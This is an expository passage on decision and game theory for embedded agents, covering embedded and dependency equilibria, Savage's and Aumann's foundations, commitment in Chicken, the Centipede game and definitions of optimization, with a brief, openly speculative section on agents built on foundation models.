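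In a subjective equilibrium, each agent can fill in the missing probabilities in its own way, but in an *embedded equilibrium* all agents must use the same distribution *q* over the universes considered possible. They use the true probabilities for acts that sometimes occur and *q*'s probabilities for acts that never do. Suppose *q* gives 49% to both cooperating, 49% to both defecting and 1% to each mismatch. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 and would expect only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. Mutual defection is not, because each player gets 1 and would expect 1.96 from cooperating.

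If *q* instead holds the other player's actual policy fixed, only mutual defection is an equilibrium, as in Nash's theory. The equilibria therefore depend on how someone outside the game decides the players are related. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that *q* could reflect a fact of nature, such as kinship, or a designer's rule that an agent plays against itself.

### What the convergence theorem requires

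The main theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which players see everyone's actions and know their own payoffs. Each agent must play an embedded best response, give every finite history a positive probability, and have a grain of truth, which here means giving positive weight to the actual universe. Then, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the agents' play and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the remaining game, with probability greater than 1 − ε. If all the agents have the same ρ, their play also comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

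The agents play best responses by construction, so the proof only has to show that their predictions become accurate. This follows from the same fact about Bayesian learning that Kalai and Lehrer used. If the beliefs aren't coupled, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's result.

The grain of truth is harder to get here than before. The actual universe contains the agent's own policy, which depends on its prior, so changing the prior to include the actual universe can change that universe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the policy "defect three times, then cooperate" happens to be one the agents consider. For agents that consider every universe a computer could run, Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles. They also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which predicts universes whose agents use the same inductor to make predictions. Unlike a reflective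 oracle, it doesn't have to assign made-up outputs to programs that never finish. But every agent must have the same prior and a limited number of queries per action, so the agents can only approximate their best responses.

### Spohn's dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already tried to justify cooperation in a single round by letting players' choices be correlated (*Dependency Equilibria*, 2007). A *dependency equilibrium* is a probability distribution over the players' joint choices in which every act a player might perform has the highest expected payoff available to that player. Each act's expected payoff is conditional on the player performing that act. For acts with probability zero, Spohn calculates it as a limit, as Meulemans and colleagues later did.

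With the payoffs above, suppose both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatched outcomes has probability 1/8. Cooperating and defecting then both have an expected payoff of 1.5, because a cooperator faces a cooperator with probability 3/4 and a defector faces one with probability 1/4. This joint distribution is therefore a dependency equilibrium. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are dependency equilibria too.

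None of this makes sense if each player's choice is independent of the other's. Spohn and Radzvilas, in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, note that theories of Nash equilibrium infer evidential independence from causal independence. On these theories, because my choice can't affect yours, it tells me nothing about yours. The concept of dependency equilibrium does not rely on this inference. The players' acts may then appear to cause each other, but *Dependency equilibria* (2024), a mathematical paper that shares Spohn's title, explains that in a standard causal model this loop becomes a common cause of both acts. Spohn had defended taking both of Newcomb's boxes since 1978, so he was looking for a causal justification of cooperation and not simply adopting evidential decision theory.

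Spohn's definition takes the correlation as given. Meulemans and colleagues describe how agents could come to believe in it and learn to play accordingly. In every universe their agents consider for a repeated game, the players choose independently given the history. The correlation exists only in an agent's beliefs, because the agent doesn't know which of those universes it is in.

### Why a simple universe contains similar agents

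The agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated because they started with a large enough α. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favors a large α. The Solomonoff prior, which AIXI uses, roughly halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. If the agent's program and an unrelated opponent's each take 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with both takes about 2,000, but a universe with two copies of the agent takes little more than 1,000, since it needs only one program and an instruction to use it twice.

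They measure how strongly a universe λ links a policy π to an environment ν by

log [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

which is zero if the prior treats the two as independent. In the example it is close to 1,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the Solomonoff prior is always coupled and that this measure has no upper limit, whichever programming language one uses to measure simplicity.

The theorem supports less cooperation than the example suggests. A universe with two copies is far more probable than one with any particular unrelated opponent, but there can be around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ unrelated opponents of that length, and their total probability may equal or exceed that of the copy. So α may still be small, and it depends on how many bits the chosen language needs to encode "use it twice." The theorem also doesn't determine what kind of correlation to expect. An opponent that runs the agent's program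 and then does the opposite takes only a few more bits to specify than a copy. An agent that believed it faced such an opponent would take its own cooperation as evidence that the opponent will defect.

### Acts the agent never takes

The cooperating agent in a single round believes that the other player would defect if the agent defected. Suppose it had instead started by believing that both cooperate with probability 1 − δ and that it alone defects with probability δ. As δ shrinks to 0, this belief also becomes certainty that both will cooperate. But under this belief the other player cooperates even if the agent defects, so defecting is worth 3 and the agent should defect. The two beliefs agree about everything that happens when both cooperate, so the agent cannot learn which is right by observing cooperation.

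In repeated games, the agent knows its own payoffs. When it must learn them too, equilibrium rules out almost no behavior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, is then part of some subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent may always take $5 because it expects $0 from taking the $10. Its belief about the $5 is accurate, and it never tests its belief about the $10. Ordinary Bayesian agents have the same weakness, but coupled beliefs can make it worse, because the agent may treat its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

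More exploration might help. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling but leave adapting it to coupled beliefs for future work. Random exploration can be dangerous when some acts do permanent harm. It would also have the security guard's problem, because an exploratory defection may not reveal how others respond to a policy of defecting.

### Evidence or symptom?

Similar agents may share genes or training, or may have found the same solution to the same problem, so their choices have a common cause. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking and cancer also have a common cause, the lesion. An opponent of evidential reasoning will say that cooperating with a copy is the same kind of mistake as giving up smoking in that problem, since the agent's choice is only evidence of what the copy will do and can't affect it.

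Meulemans and colleagues reply that treating an act as an intervention from outside makes sense only for an agent that really is outside. An embedded agent's decision is part of how its universe unfolds, and an agent that ignores what its decision reveals about similar agents predicts less accurately. This argument works well for predicting what others will do, but it doesn't settle how to choose. Once an agent is almost sure of its next act, performing it reveals almost nothing new, so a causal reasoner with the same beliefs predicts what actually happens equally well. The embedded agent and the causal reasoner make different predictions about acts they don't perform, and nobody can check those predictions.

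The measure of similarity doesn't separate evidence from symptoms either, because it includes any correlation, whatever its source. For example, Meulemans and colleagues let an ordinary Bayesian agent consider the hypothesis that its environment *copies* its move. Given the same α, that agent also learns to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. The embedded agent believes only that the two go together. In a lesion case, an embedded agent whose prior linked some harmless act to a bad universe would avoid the act, and so would never discover its mistake.

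The better argument for coupled beliefs is that copies who have them get 2 per round, while causal reasoners get 1. The same comparison favors taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, and a causal theorist will answer it the same way in both cases.

### When similarity is misjudged

In the repeated game, an agent that wrongly suspects its opponent of being a copy loses little. Suppose the agent with α = 0.25 meets a player who always defects. After three rounds it is 53% sure it has met a copy, and it cooperates. It gets 0 instead of 1, sees the mismatch, and drops the hypothesis for good. An impostor could imitate the agent for longer and then betray it, but would gain only 1 in that round and face defection in every later round.

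An agent has no such protection in a single round. If a fraction *t* of the opponents it meets are copies of it, always cooperating earns it 2t − 1 more per game than always defecting. An agent that cooperates because it thinks 90% are copies, when only 30% are, earns 0.4 less per game than it would by defecting. An agent that defects because it thinks 30% are copies, when 90% are, earns 0.8 less than it would by cooperating.

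Near-copies can fail to cooperate. Suppose two programs differ only in α, which is 0.25 for one and 0.15 for the other. Both defect for three rounds. In the fourth, the first cooperates, but the second defects because it assigns only a 37% probability to facing a copy. Both then correctly conclude that they aren't exact copies, and they defect forever. A richer prior could include partial similarity, but the agents would still have to learn how a difference in code affects behavior, a question that Demski and Garrabrant leave open.

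### From ideal agents to language models

The theorems are about agents that no computer can run, and the theorems that allow for every computable universe also require all the agents to share an oracle. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that the theory is still a useful idealization of agents built on *foundation models*, large neural networks that learn to predict sequences of text or other data. Such a network can predict an agent's outputs and observations in a single stream, as ρ does. Many agents that run on the same network might coordinate with little communication because each can use itself as a guide to the others.

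This part of the work is an analogy with no experiments behind it. The ideal agent updates its beliefs exactly on one unbroken history, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes. It is an open problem whether this training produces forecasts that anticipate how other learners will change. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation to lack a grain of truth and don't know how well the predictions would hold up without one. Sharing a network also doesn't make two agents exact copies. With different instructions and histories, they may be more like the programs with α = 0.25 and α = 0.15, which shared almost all their code and stopped cooperating after one attempt.

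## Whether these failures are special cases of maximization or gaps in it

Some people who study these problems think a maximizer with the right beliefs, or the right list of options, could handle all of them. Others think an agent among other agents needs a second principle besides maximization. They disagree partly because "optimization" has at least three meanings.

### Three meanings of "optimization"

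In mathematics, an optimization problem is a set of options and a function that gives each one a number. The solution is the option with the highest (or lowest) number, whether or not anyone wants it. In this sense, a fixed-point problem is an optimization problem too. The correct forecast for the bridge minimizes the squared gap between the forecast and the probability it produces, (0.85 − 1.5p)², which is zero at 56.7%. A Nash equilibrium minimizes the sum of what each player could gain by switching acts alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this sum is 4 if both players cooperate and 0 if both defect. But neither player is trying to minimize it, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

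"Optimization" can also mean a norm for choice, such as "pick the act with the highest expected utility." A norm can fail by recommending a bad act, or by recommending a different act as soon as the agent decides to follow it, as in Death in Damascus.

Finally, optimization can be a process in the world, such as a thermostat warming a room or a learning algorithm adjusting its parameters. The xy game shows how much the three meanings can differ. A mathematician can find its equilibrium by minimizing a function, and both players follow a sensible rule, but the process goes around in circles.

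### Other people as uncertain events

The simplest defense of maximization treats other people as one more source of uncertainty, like the weather. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) argued that a player should estimate how likely the others are to take each action, then maximize expected utility. According to Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, Kadane and Larkey wanted to drop equilibrium entirely, along with any analysis of what players believe about one another's beliefs. The probabilities would come from fields such as cognitive psychology. Whether a game had two players or ten would hardly matter, but whether they played it once or many times would matter more.

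Harsanyi (1982), in a comment on their paper, objected that this throws away useful information: the players are rational and expect each other to be. The mineral-water market shows how useful that information can be. Firm 2 should never sell more than 6 units, because 6 is best even if it has the market to itself. Firm 1 should therefore sell at least 3. Firm 2 can work this out, so it shouldn't sell more than 4.5, and firm 1 should then sell at least 3.75. The same reasoning applies with the firms swapped, and repeating it leaves only the equilibrium, where each firm sells 4 units.

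Economists call choices that survive this kind of reasoning *rationalizable*. In matching pennies the reasoning rules out nothing, since heads is the best response to some beliefs and tails to others. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, doubts that players can learn enough to reach equilibrium in a game they play only once. He admits that the theory predicts behavior much less well without equilibrium.

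Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, tried to keep both the probabilities and the equilibrium. In his model, a "state of the world" specifies everything that anyone might be uncertain about, including what each player does. Each player has some private information about the state and maximizes expected utility given that information. His theorem about correlated equilibrium uses this model and assumes that all players start from the same probabilities.

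One of his examples is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the three outcomes without a crash are equally likely, and each driver's information indicates only which act to choose. When Ann's information indicates swerving, Ben is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving then gives her 4 on average and going straight gives her 3.5, so she swerves. When it indicates going straight, she knows Ben will swerve, so she goes straight and gets 7 instead of 6. Ben reasons the same way, and each averages 5. If they randomized independently, the only equilibrium would have each going straight one time in three, for an average of about 4.67.

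Each player in this model makes a definite choice instead of randomizing, and the probabilities attached to Ann's choice describe Ben's uncertainty about it. Unlike an evidential reasoner, Ann doesn't treat her choice as evidence about Ben. According to Aumann, she learns about Ben from the information that leads her to the choice, and the choice itself adds nothing to that.

Much depends on the assumption that everyone starts from the same probabilities. Aumann shows this with a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player has one safe option and two risky ones. If both play safe, the first wins 1 from the second. If both take risks, the first wins 9 when their choices match and loses 9 when they don't. Suppose the first thinks a match is twice as likely as a mismatch, whichever risky option he takes, and the second thinks the opposite. Both expect to win 3, so both take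 the risk, although they can't both be right. If they had started from the same probabilities, the safe options would have been the only equilibrium.

Aumann defends the common prior assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, whereas their tastes may differ without anyone being mistaken. This seems reasonable as an ideal, but it doesn't explain how two strangers come to have the same prior. Frahm (2015) argues in *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality* that the assumption also conflicts with the rest of the model, because it leaves some player unable to predict the others from private information.

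### What Savage's theorem needs

The usual argument that a rational agent must have probabilities for what other people will do relies on a theorem that Savage published in 1954. He started with a set of states and a set of consequences, and defined an act as any assignment of consequences to states. Taking an umbrella is an act in this sense, but so is "get soaked if it stays dry, and stay dry if it rains." The agent has to rank all such acts, including those that nobody could perform.

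Savage's axioms require this ranking to put all the acts in a consistent order. An act that is better if some event happens, and also better if it doesn't, must be better overall, which is a form of dominance. The size of a prize must not affect which of two events the agent would rather bet on. From these axioms and a few others, Savage proved that the agent ranks acts by expected utility, using some set of probabilities. We can infer those probabilities from the agent's bets. If the walker is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and winning a dollar with a known 60% chance, her probability of rain is 0.6.

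The states also can't depend on which act the agent chooses or on which acts are available to her. Rain meets both conditions, since neither being offered a bet on rain nor taking it affects the weather. Newcomb's predictor puts the first condition in doubt, because the contents of the box are at least correlated with the choice. The second fails with ordinary opponents, who respond to what the agent is able to do.

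Measuring Alice's probability that Bob will choose Right, for instance, would require offering her a new act that pays off only if he does. But Bob chooses by working out which of her existing acts Alice will choose, so the new act may change his choice. Aumann and Dreze write that nobody before them seems to have noticed this difficulty. *Nested Identification of Subjective Probabilities* (Drèze, 2005) adds that a game has a fixed list of strategies, which one can't extend at will.

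Offering small bets on the side doesn't avoid the problem, as Aumann and Dreze show with an example from Sergiu Hart. Two players choose between A and B. Both get 1 if they both choose A, 7 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. One would expect both to choose B. Now give each player an extra 8 if the *other* chooses A:

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 + 8 = 9 | 0 |
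| Choose B | 0 + 8 = 8 | 7 |

Neither player can influence their own bonus, so their incentives given the other's choice don't change, and neither do the equilibria. But each player now gets 9 at A and only 7 at B. Under a well-known theory of how players select among equilibria, they choose B in the original game and A in the new one. A bet meant to measure the probability of A may therefore raise that probability.

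A deeper problem is that it is unclear what it means for a player to prefer one strategy to another. Up dominates Down for Alice, but if she could choose which of the two to have as her only option, she should choose Down, because of how Bob would respond. Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, shows more generally that ordering and dominance, two of the least controversial axioms, are incompatible with some elementary principles of game theory. He concludes that there needs to be "a divorce" between game theory and individual decision theory.

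Pierpaolo Battigalli suggested a way to apply Savage's axioms to games. He imagined an exact copy of Alice who isn't in the game and whose choices affect nobody in it. The copy can bet on what Bob will do as a small gambler bets on a horse race, so the axioms apply to her, and her probabilities must also be Alice's. Hammond turns this idea into a proof in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*. One drawback is that the copy must give some positive probability to every strategy the others might use, whereas standard game theory often assigns zero.

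This is a good answer for ordinary opponents but not for a predictor. If a copy of the player in Newcomb's problem has to choose between one and two boxes, her choice, unlike a gambler's bet on a horse race, is evidence of what the original chose, and therefore of what the box contains.

Aumann and Dreze's own solution uses only strategies the player already has. They assume that she can compare playing a strategy with receiving an outcome, and with lotteries over both. Suppose Alice is indifferent between playing Up and receiving a payoff of 1.5. Since Up is worth 1 if Bob chooses Left and 3 if he chooses Right, her probability of Right must be 1/4. Aumann and Dreze prove that such preferences always fit some set of probabilities, as long as they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and a dominance condition. However, these preferences may be impossible to observe. Offering Alice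 the 1.5 would change the game again, and they say they have no fully satisfactory way around this. Similarly, Lehtinen (2011) argues in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma never get to choose directly between both cooperating and both defecting, so their play can't reveal which they prefer.

The dominance condition requires the player to prefer one option to another if it gives a better result whatever the other party does. In Newcomb's problem that means taking both boxes, and in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy it means defecting. The theorem therefore can't support maximizing against beliefs in those cases without assuming the causal decision theorist's answer.

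This approach works well for someone who already has a forecast of what the others will do. It doesn't explain where good forecasts come from, which is the grain-of-truth problem again, and it needs either a shared starting point or a theory of how people form beliefs. It also doesn't explain by itself why Alice gains by losing an option. Its defenders can reply that losing the option changes her beliefs about Bob, and that she should have included this effect when deciding whether to give the option up. That amounts to adding commitments to the things she can choose.

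### Choosing policies, commitments or programs

On this second view, single-agent reasoning fails only because it maximizes over acts when the environment responds to something else. The agent should choose a policy if a predictor responds to policies, a commitment if a rival responds to commitments, and her code if other programs read it. The policy-level decision theorists hold a view of this kind, and Stackelberg's market leader and the infra-Bayesian agent both act on it.

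It also largely explains how an agent can gain by giving up options. Hammond describes how Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would make him steer onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Hammond treats this as finding a new option, hearing the song without being able to wreck the ship, even though it looks like giving one up.

Maximizing V(p, p) handles Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker and Alice's announced coin toss. It also explains why the man in Damascus should randomize, since the even mixture is the best policy there. In all these cases, though, only one party chooses a policy. The predictor, the driver and Bob respond to that policy by rules the agent can take as given.

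The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. If Ann does this first, Ben's best response is to swerve, so she gets 7 and he gets 2. If Ben does it first, he gets 7. But both drivers can follow the same advice, and if they throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken decide simultaneously whether to commit to going straight. A driver who doesn't commit sees whether the other has, then responds. If neither commits, they play ordinary Chicken and randomize independently, each with an expected payoff of about 4.67.

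| | Ben commits | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ann commits | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Ann waits | 2, 7 | 4.67, 4.67 |

This is another game of Chicken, with "commit" in place of "go straight." Committing is best for Ann if Ben waits, and waiting is best if he commits. Ann can't decide just by choosing the best policy, because which policy is best depends on Ben's. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each commits with probability 7/13. Their average payoff is only about 3.2 each, and the chance of a crash is 31%, compared with 11% if neither could commit.

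Committing sooner may not help. Each driver wants to commit before the other does, which is a reason to commit before learning much about the other. Waiting to learn whether the other driver usually gives way may let that driver commit first, but a driver who doesn't wait may crash into someone who reasoned the same way. Ben could also adopt a policy of ignoring commitments, and go straight even if Ann has thrown out her wheel. If Ann knows this in advance, she will keep her wheel and swerve. But she could have adopted the same policy, so now the race is to be the first to ignore the other's commitments. For updateless agents, it isn't clear what "first" means, since each chooses a policy as if it had not yet observed anything.

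Programs that read each other can make their commitments conditional, which adds better outcomes. In Chicken, a driver can hold the other to a payoff of 2 by always going straight. By Tennenholtz's theorem, it is therefore a program equilibrium for both drivers to swerve and get 6 each. The outcomes that pay 7 to one driver and 2 to the other are also program equilibria. But the problem of mismatched programs remains, and it is worse here. If each driver submits a program designed to secure 7, each program punishes the mismatch by going straight, and the drivers crash.

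Exact copies are the exception: they face a single maximization problem, but only because they share one policy and want the same thing from it. If both drivers swerve with probability s, each expects 9s − 3s², which is highest at s = 1, so both swerve and get 6. Two different people choosing a joint policy would face several maximum problems, as the trader does, and someone would have to decide whose payoff to maximize. A theory of policy choice therefore still needs a way to determine who responds to whom, or an equilibrium for agents who choose simultaneously.

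### Self-consistency as a separate requirement

Equilibrium recurs in these failures, so it may be a principle separate from maximization. Von Neumann and Morgenstern held that a trader dealing with other traders doesn't face a maximum problem at all. Nash's equilibrium, Jeffrey's ratifiability and performative stability are all forms of self-consistency. In a potential game, a single function captures the equilibrium condition for all the players. For games in general, the only functions that do so are artificial, such as the sum of the gains players could make by changing strategy, which no player cares about.

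The best argument for requiring choices to be self-consistent is that an agent who can still change her mind has no reason to keep a choice that isn't. Deliberation, learning and retraining can therefore settle only on self-consistent choices.

Sometimes no act is ratifiable, as with the Mean Demon, or no forecast is correct, as with the city that bans trucks at a forecast of 50%. Letting people randomize usually solves this, but only if they are willing to. *Equilibrium Without Independence* points out that players who don't maximize expected utility may have no equilibrium even in ordinary games.

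The missing assumption is the independence axiom, which implies that someone who is indifferent between two acts is also indifferent to tossing a coin between them. Suppose both players in matching pennies dislike leaving the choice to a coin. Each will then pick a side for certain, but whatever sides they pick, one player will want to switch, so there is no equilibrium. *Equilibrium Without Independence* shows that Nash's guarantee that an equilibrium exists can fail without the axiom. Self-consistency is therefore less separate from maximization than it first appears, because the guarantee depends on what expected utility theory says about coin tosses. One way out is Aumann's reading of the probabilities, in which 50% describes only what each player believes about the other, so neither has to toss a coin.

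In other cases, several choices pass the test. Arntzenius's rule of picking the one with the highest utility is itself a form of maximization, and it fails in Chicken because the drivers rank the equilibria differently.

Events before the game may help instead. Suppose Ann could have had a payoff of 5 without playing Chicken, and Ben saw her turn it down. The three Nash equilibria are worth 2, 4.67 and 7 to her. If she is rational and expects one of them to be played, it must be the one that pays 7, so Ben should swerve. Game theorists call this reasoning *forward induction*. Hammond points out that it makes a game's solution depend on facts that the usual description leaves out. Forward induction also gives Ben a reason to turn down an outside payoff himself before the game.

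The hardest case for self-consistency is a game where the only outcome that passes is a bad one. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual example, but the *Centipede*, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, makes the cost much larger. In the version that Hammond gives, two players take turns, and either can stop the game on their turn. The payoffs are as follows if each player has up to 50 turns:

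| When the game ends | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops on turn 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second player stops on turn 1 | 0 | 2 |
| First player stops on turn 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second player stops on turn 2 | 1 | 3 |
| … | … | … |
| Second player stops on turn 50 | 49 | 51 |
| Nobody stops | 51 | 50 |

On the last turn, the second player gets 51 by stopping and 50 by continuing. Knowing this, the first player should stop one turn earlier, to get 50 instead of 49. The same argument applies to every earlier turn, so the first player should stop at once, and the two get 1 and 0 when they could have had 51 and 50.

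Rosenthal and the economist Ken Binmore found this reasoning unconvincing. Suppose the players have both continued 20 times. According to the argument, this should never happen, so the first player has good reason to doubt that the second will follow it on the next turn. Continuing risks a loss of 1 and might gain a great deal. The second player can reason the same way, and both can see that continuing encourages the other to continue. The argument for stopping at once therefore relies on predictions about later turns that the players would no longer believe when they got there.

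The value of self-consistency depends on the agent's purpose. For a forecaster it means publishing a number that turns out to be right, which is usually what the public wants, but for the player in Newcomb's problem it means giving up $979,000 on average. The requirement also no longer applies to an agent who can bind herself. Alice's even mixture fails the test, but this doesn't matter once she can't switch to Up. So self-consistency looks more like a limit on agents who remain free to reconsider than a universal requirement of rationality. It explains which choices those agents can settle on, but another principle is needed to choose among them or to determine when binding oneself to a better choice is worthwhile.

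### Optimization seen from outside

The discussion so far has taken the point of view of an agent making a choice. Optimization can also be described from the point of view of an observer who knows nothing about beliefs or reasons. Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 to measure it by how improbable the result is. The observer ranks all the possible outcomes by how well they serve some goal, then finds the share that are at least as good as the actual one. If that share is 1 in 1,024, the process has exerted 10 bits of optimization, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

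Alex Flint's 2020 definition of optimization doesn't require a ranking. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even when something disturbs it. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl qualifies, and so does a house under construction together with its builders, who will repair the damage after a storm. Because the definition covers the whole system, it doesn't require separating the agent from its environment, which makes it attractive for embedded agents like Emmy, who has no clear boundary.

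It also counts a process as optimization when nobody is aiming at the result. Suppose each of the two mineral-water firms keeps adjusting its output to the other's latest output. If a shock moves them to 6 and 2 units, they move to 5 and 3, then to 4.5 and 3.5, and continue toward 4 each. Together they are an optimizing system whose target is the equilibrium, although each would earn more if both sold 3.

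Two optimizers with conflicting goals are harder to interpret. Suppose a room has a heater set to 24 °C and an air conditioner set to 18 °C, and each works harder the further the room is from its setting. If they are equally strong, the room settles at 21 °C and returns there after someone opens and closes a window. To an observer, the room seems to have one thermostat, set to a temperature that neither machine is set to. If the heater is twice as strong, the room settles at 22 °C. The apparent target depends on the machines' relative strength as well as their goals, and an observer who sees only the temperature can't separate the two effects.

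Yudkowsky's measure has a similar problem. By the heater's own ranking, 21 °C is a mediocre result, so the heater appears weak even if it could easily have reached 24 °C on its own.

In the xy game, the players together have no target. If something knocks them off their circle, they follow another one. The pair isn't an optimizing system by Flint's definition, even though each player always moves to increase their own payoff. One can still call player 1 an optimizer, because x would rise to its limit if y stayed at some positive value. But this assumes that player 2 doesn't react, and that assumption fails when other agents are present. An outside definition needs a rule for dividing credit between optimizers, and that rule has to specify how each would have done against some fixed opposition.

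Under this definition, cycles and learners that never settle are systems that don't steer toward anything, so they are no longer paradoxes. But the definition doesn't help an agent choose what to do. For example, a player in Newcomb's problem can't decide whether to take one box or both just by knowing that some physical systems reliably end up with a million dollars.

Flint has also warned against a division that underlies much of the theory, between an environment that changes and an agent that follows a fixed policy. The division is harmless for a robot vacuum cleaner that runs the same program every day, but people change through what happens to them and what they do. Someone who puts off a task on the assumption that he will be just as willing tomorrow may be forming a habit of putting things off. Someone who sees another person as running a fixed program may not try to negotiate, because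 he assumes the other person can't be persuaded.

Flint applies the same point to Newcomb's problem. A player may think of himself as the kind of person who takes both boxes, conclude that the predictor has already seen this, and take both. According to Flint, the player has no such fixed inner rule, and a good enough predictor would have known that too. This is a useful argument against fatalism, but it doesn't settle the problem, because the predictor will also have foreseen any last-minute change of mind.

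The warning also applies to V(p, r), which assumes the agent has a policy p for others to respond to. One can try to restore this assumption by treating the way the agent changes as part of a larger policy, much as a learning algorithm is a fixed rule for revising behavior. That works for a program whose learning rule never changes. But if every part of the agent can change, including the rule for changing it, its "policy" is just a description of everything it would ever do, and it is no longer clear that anyone chose it.
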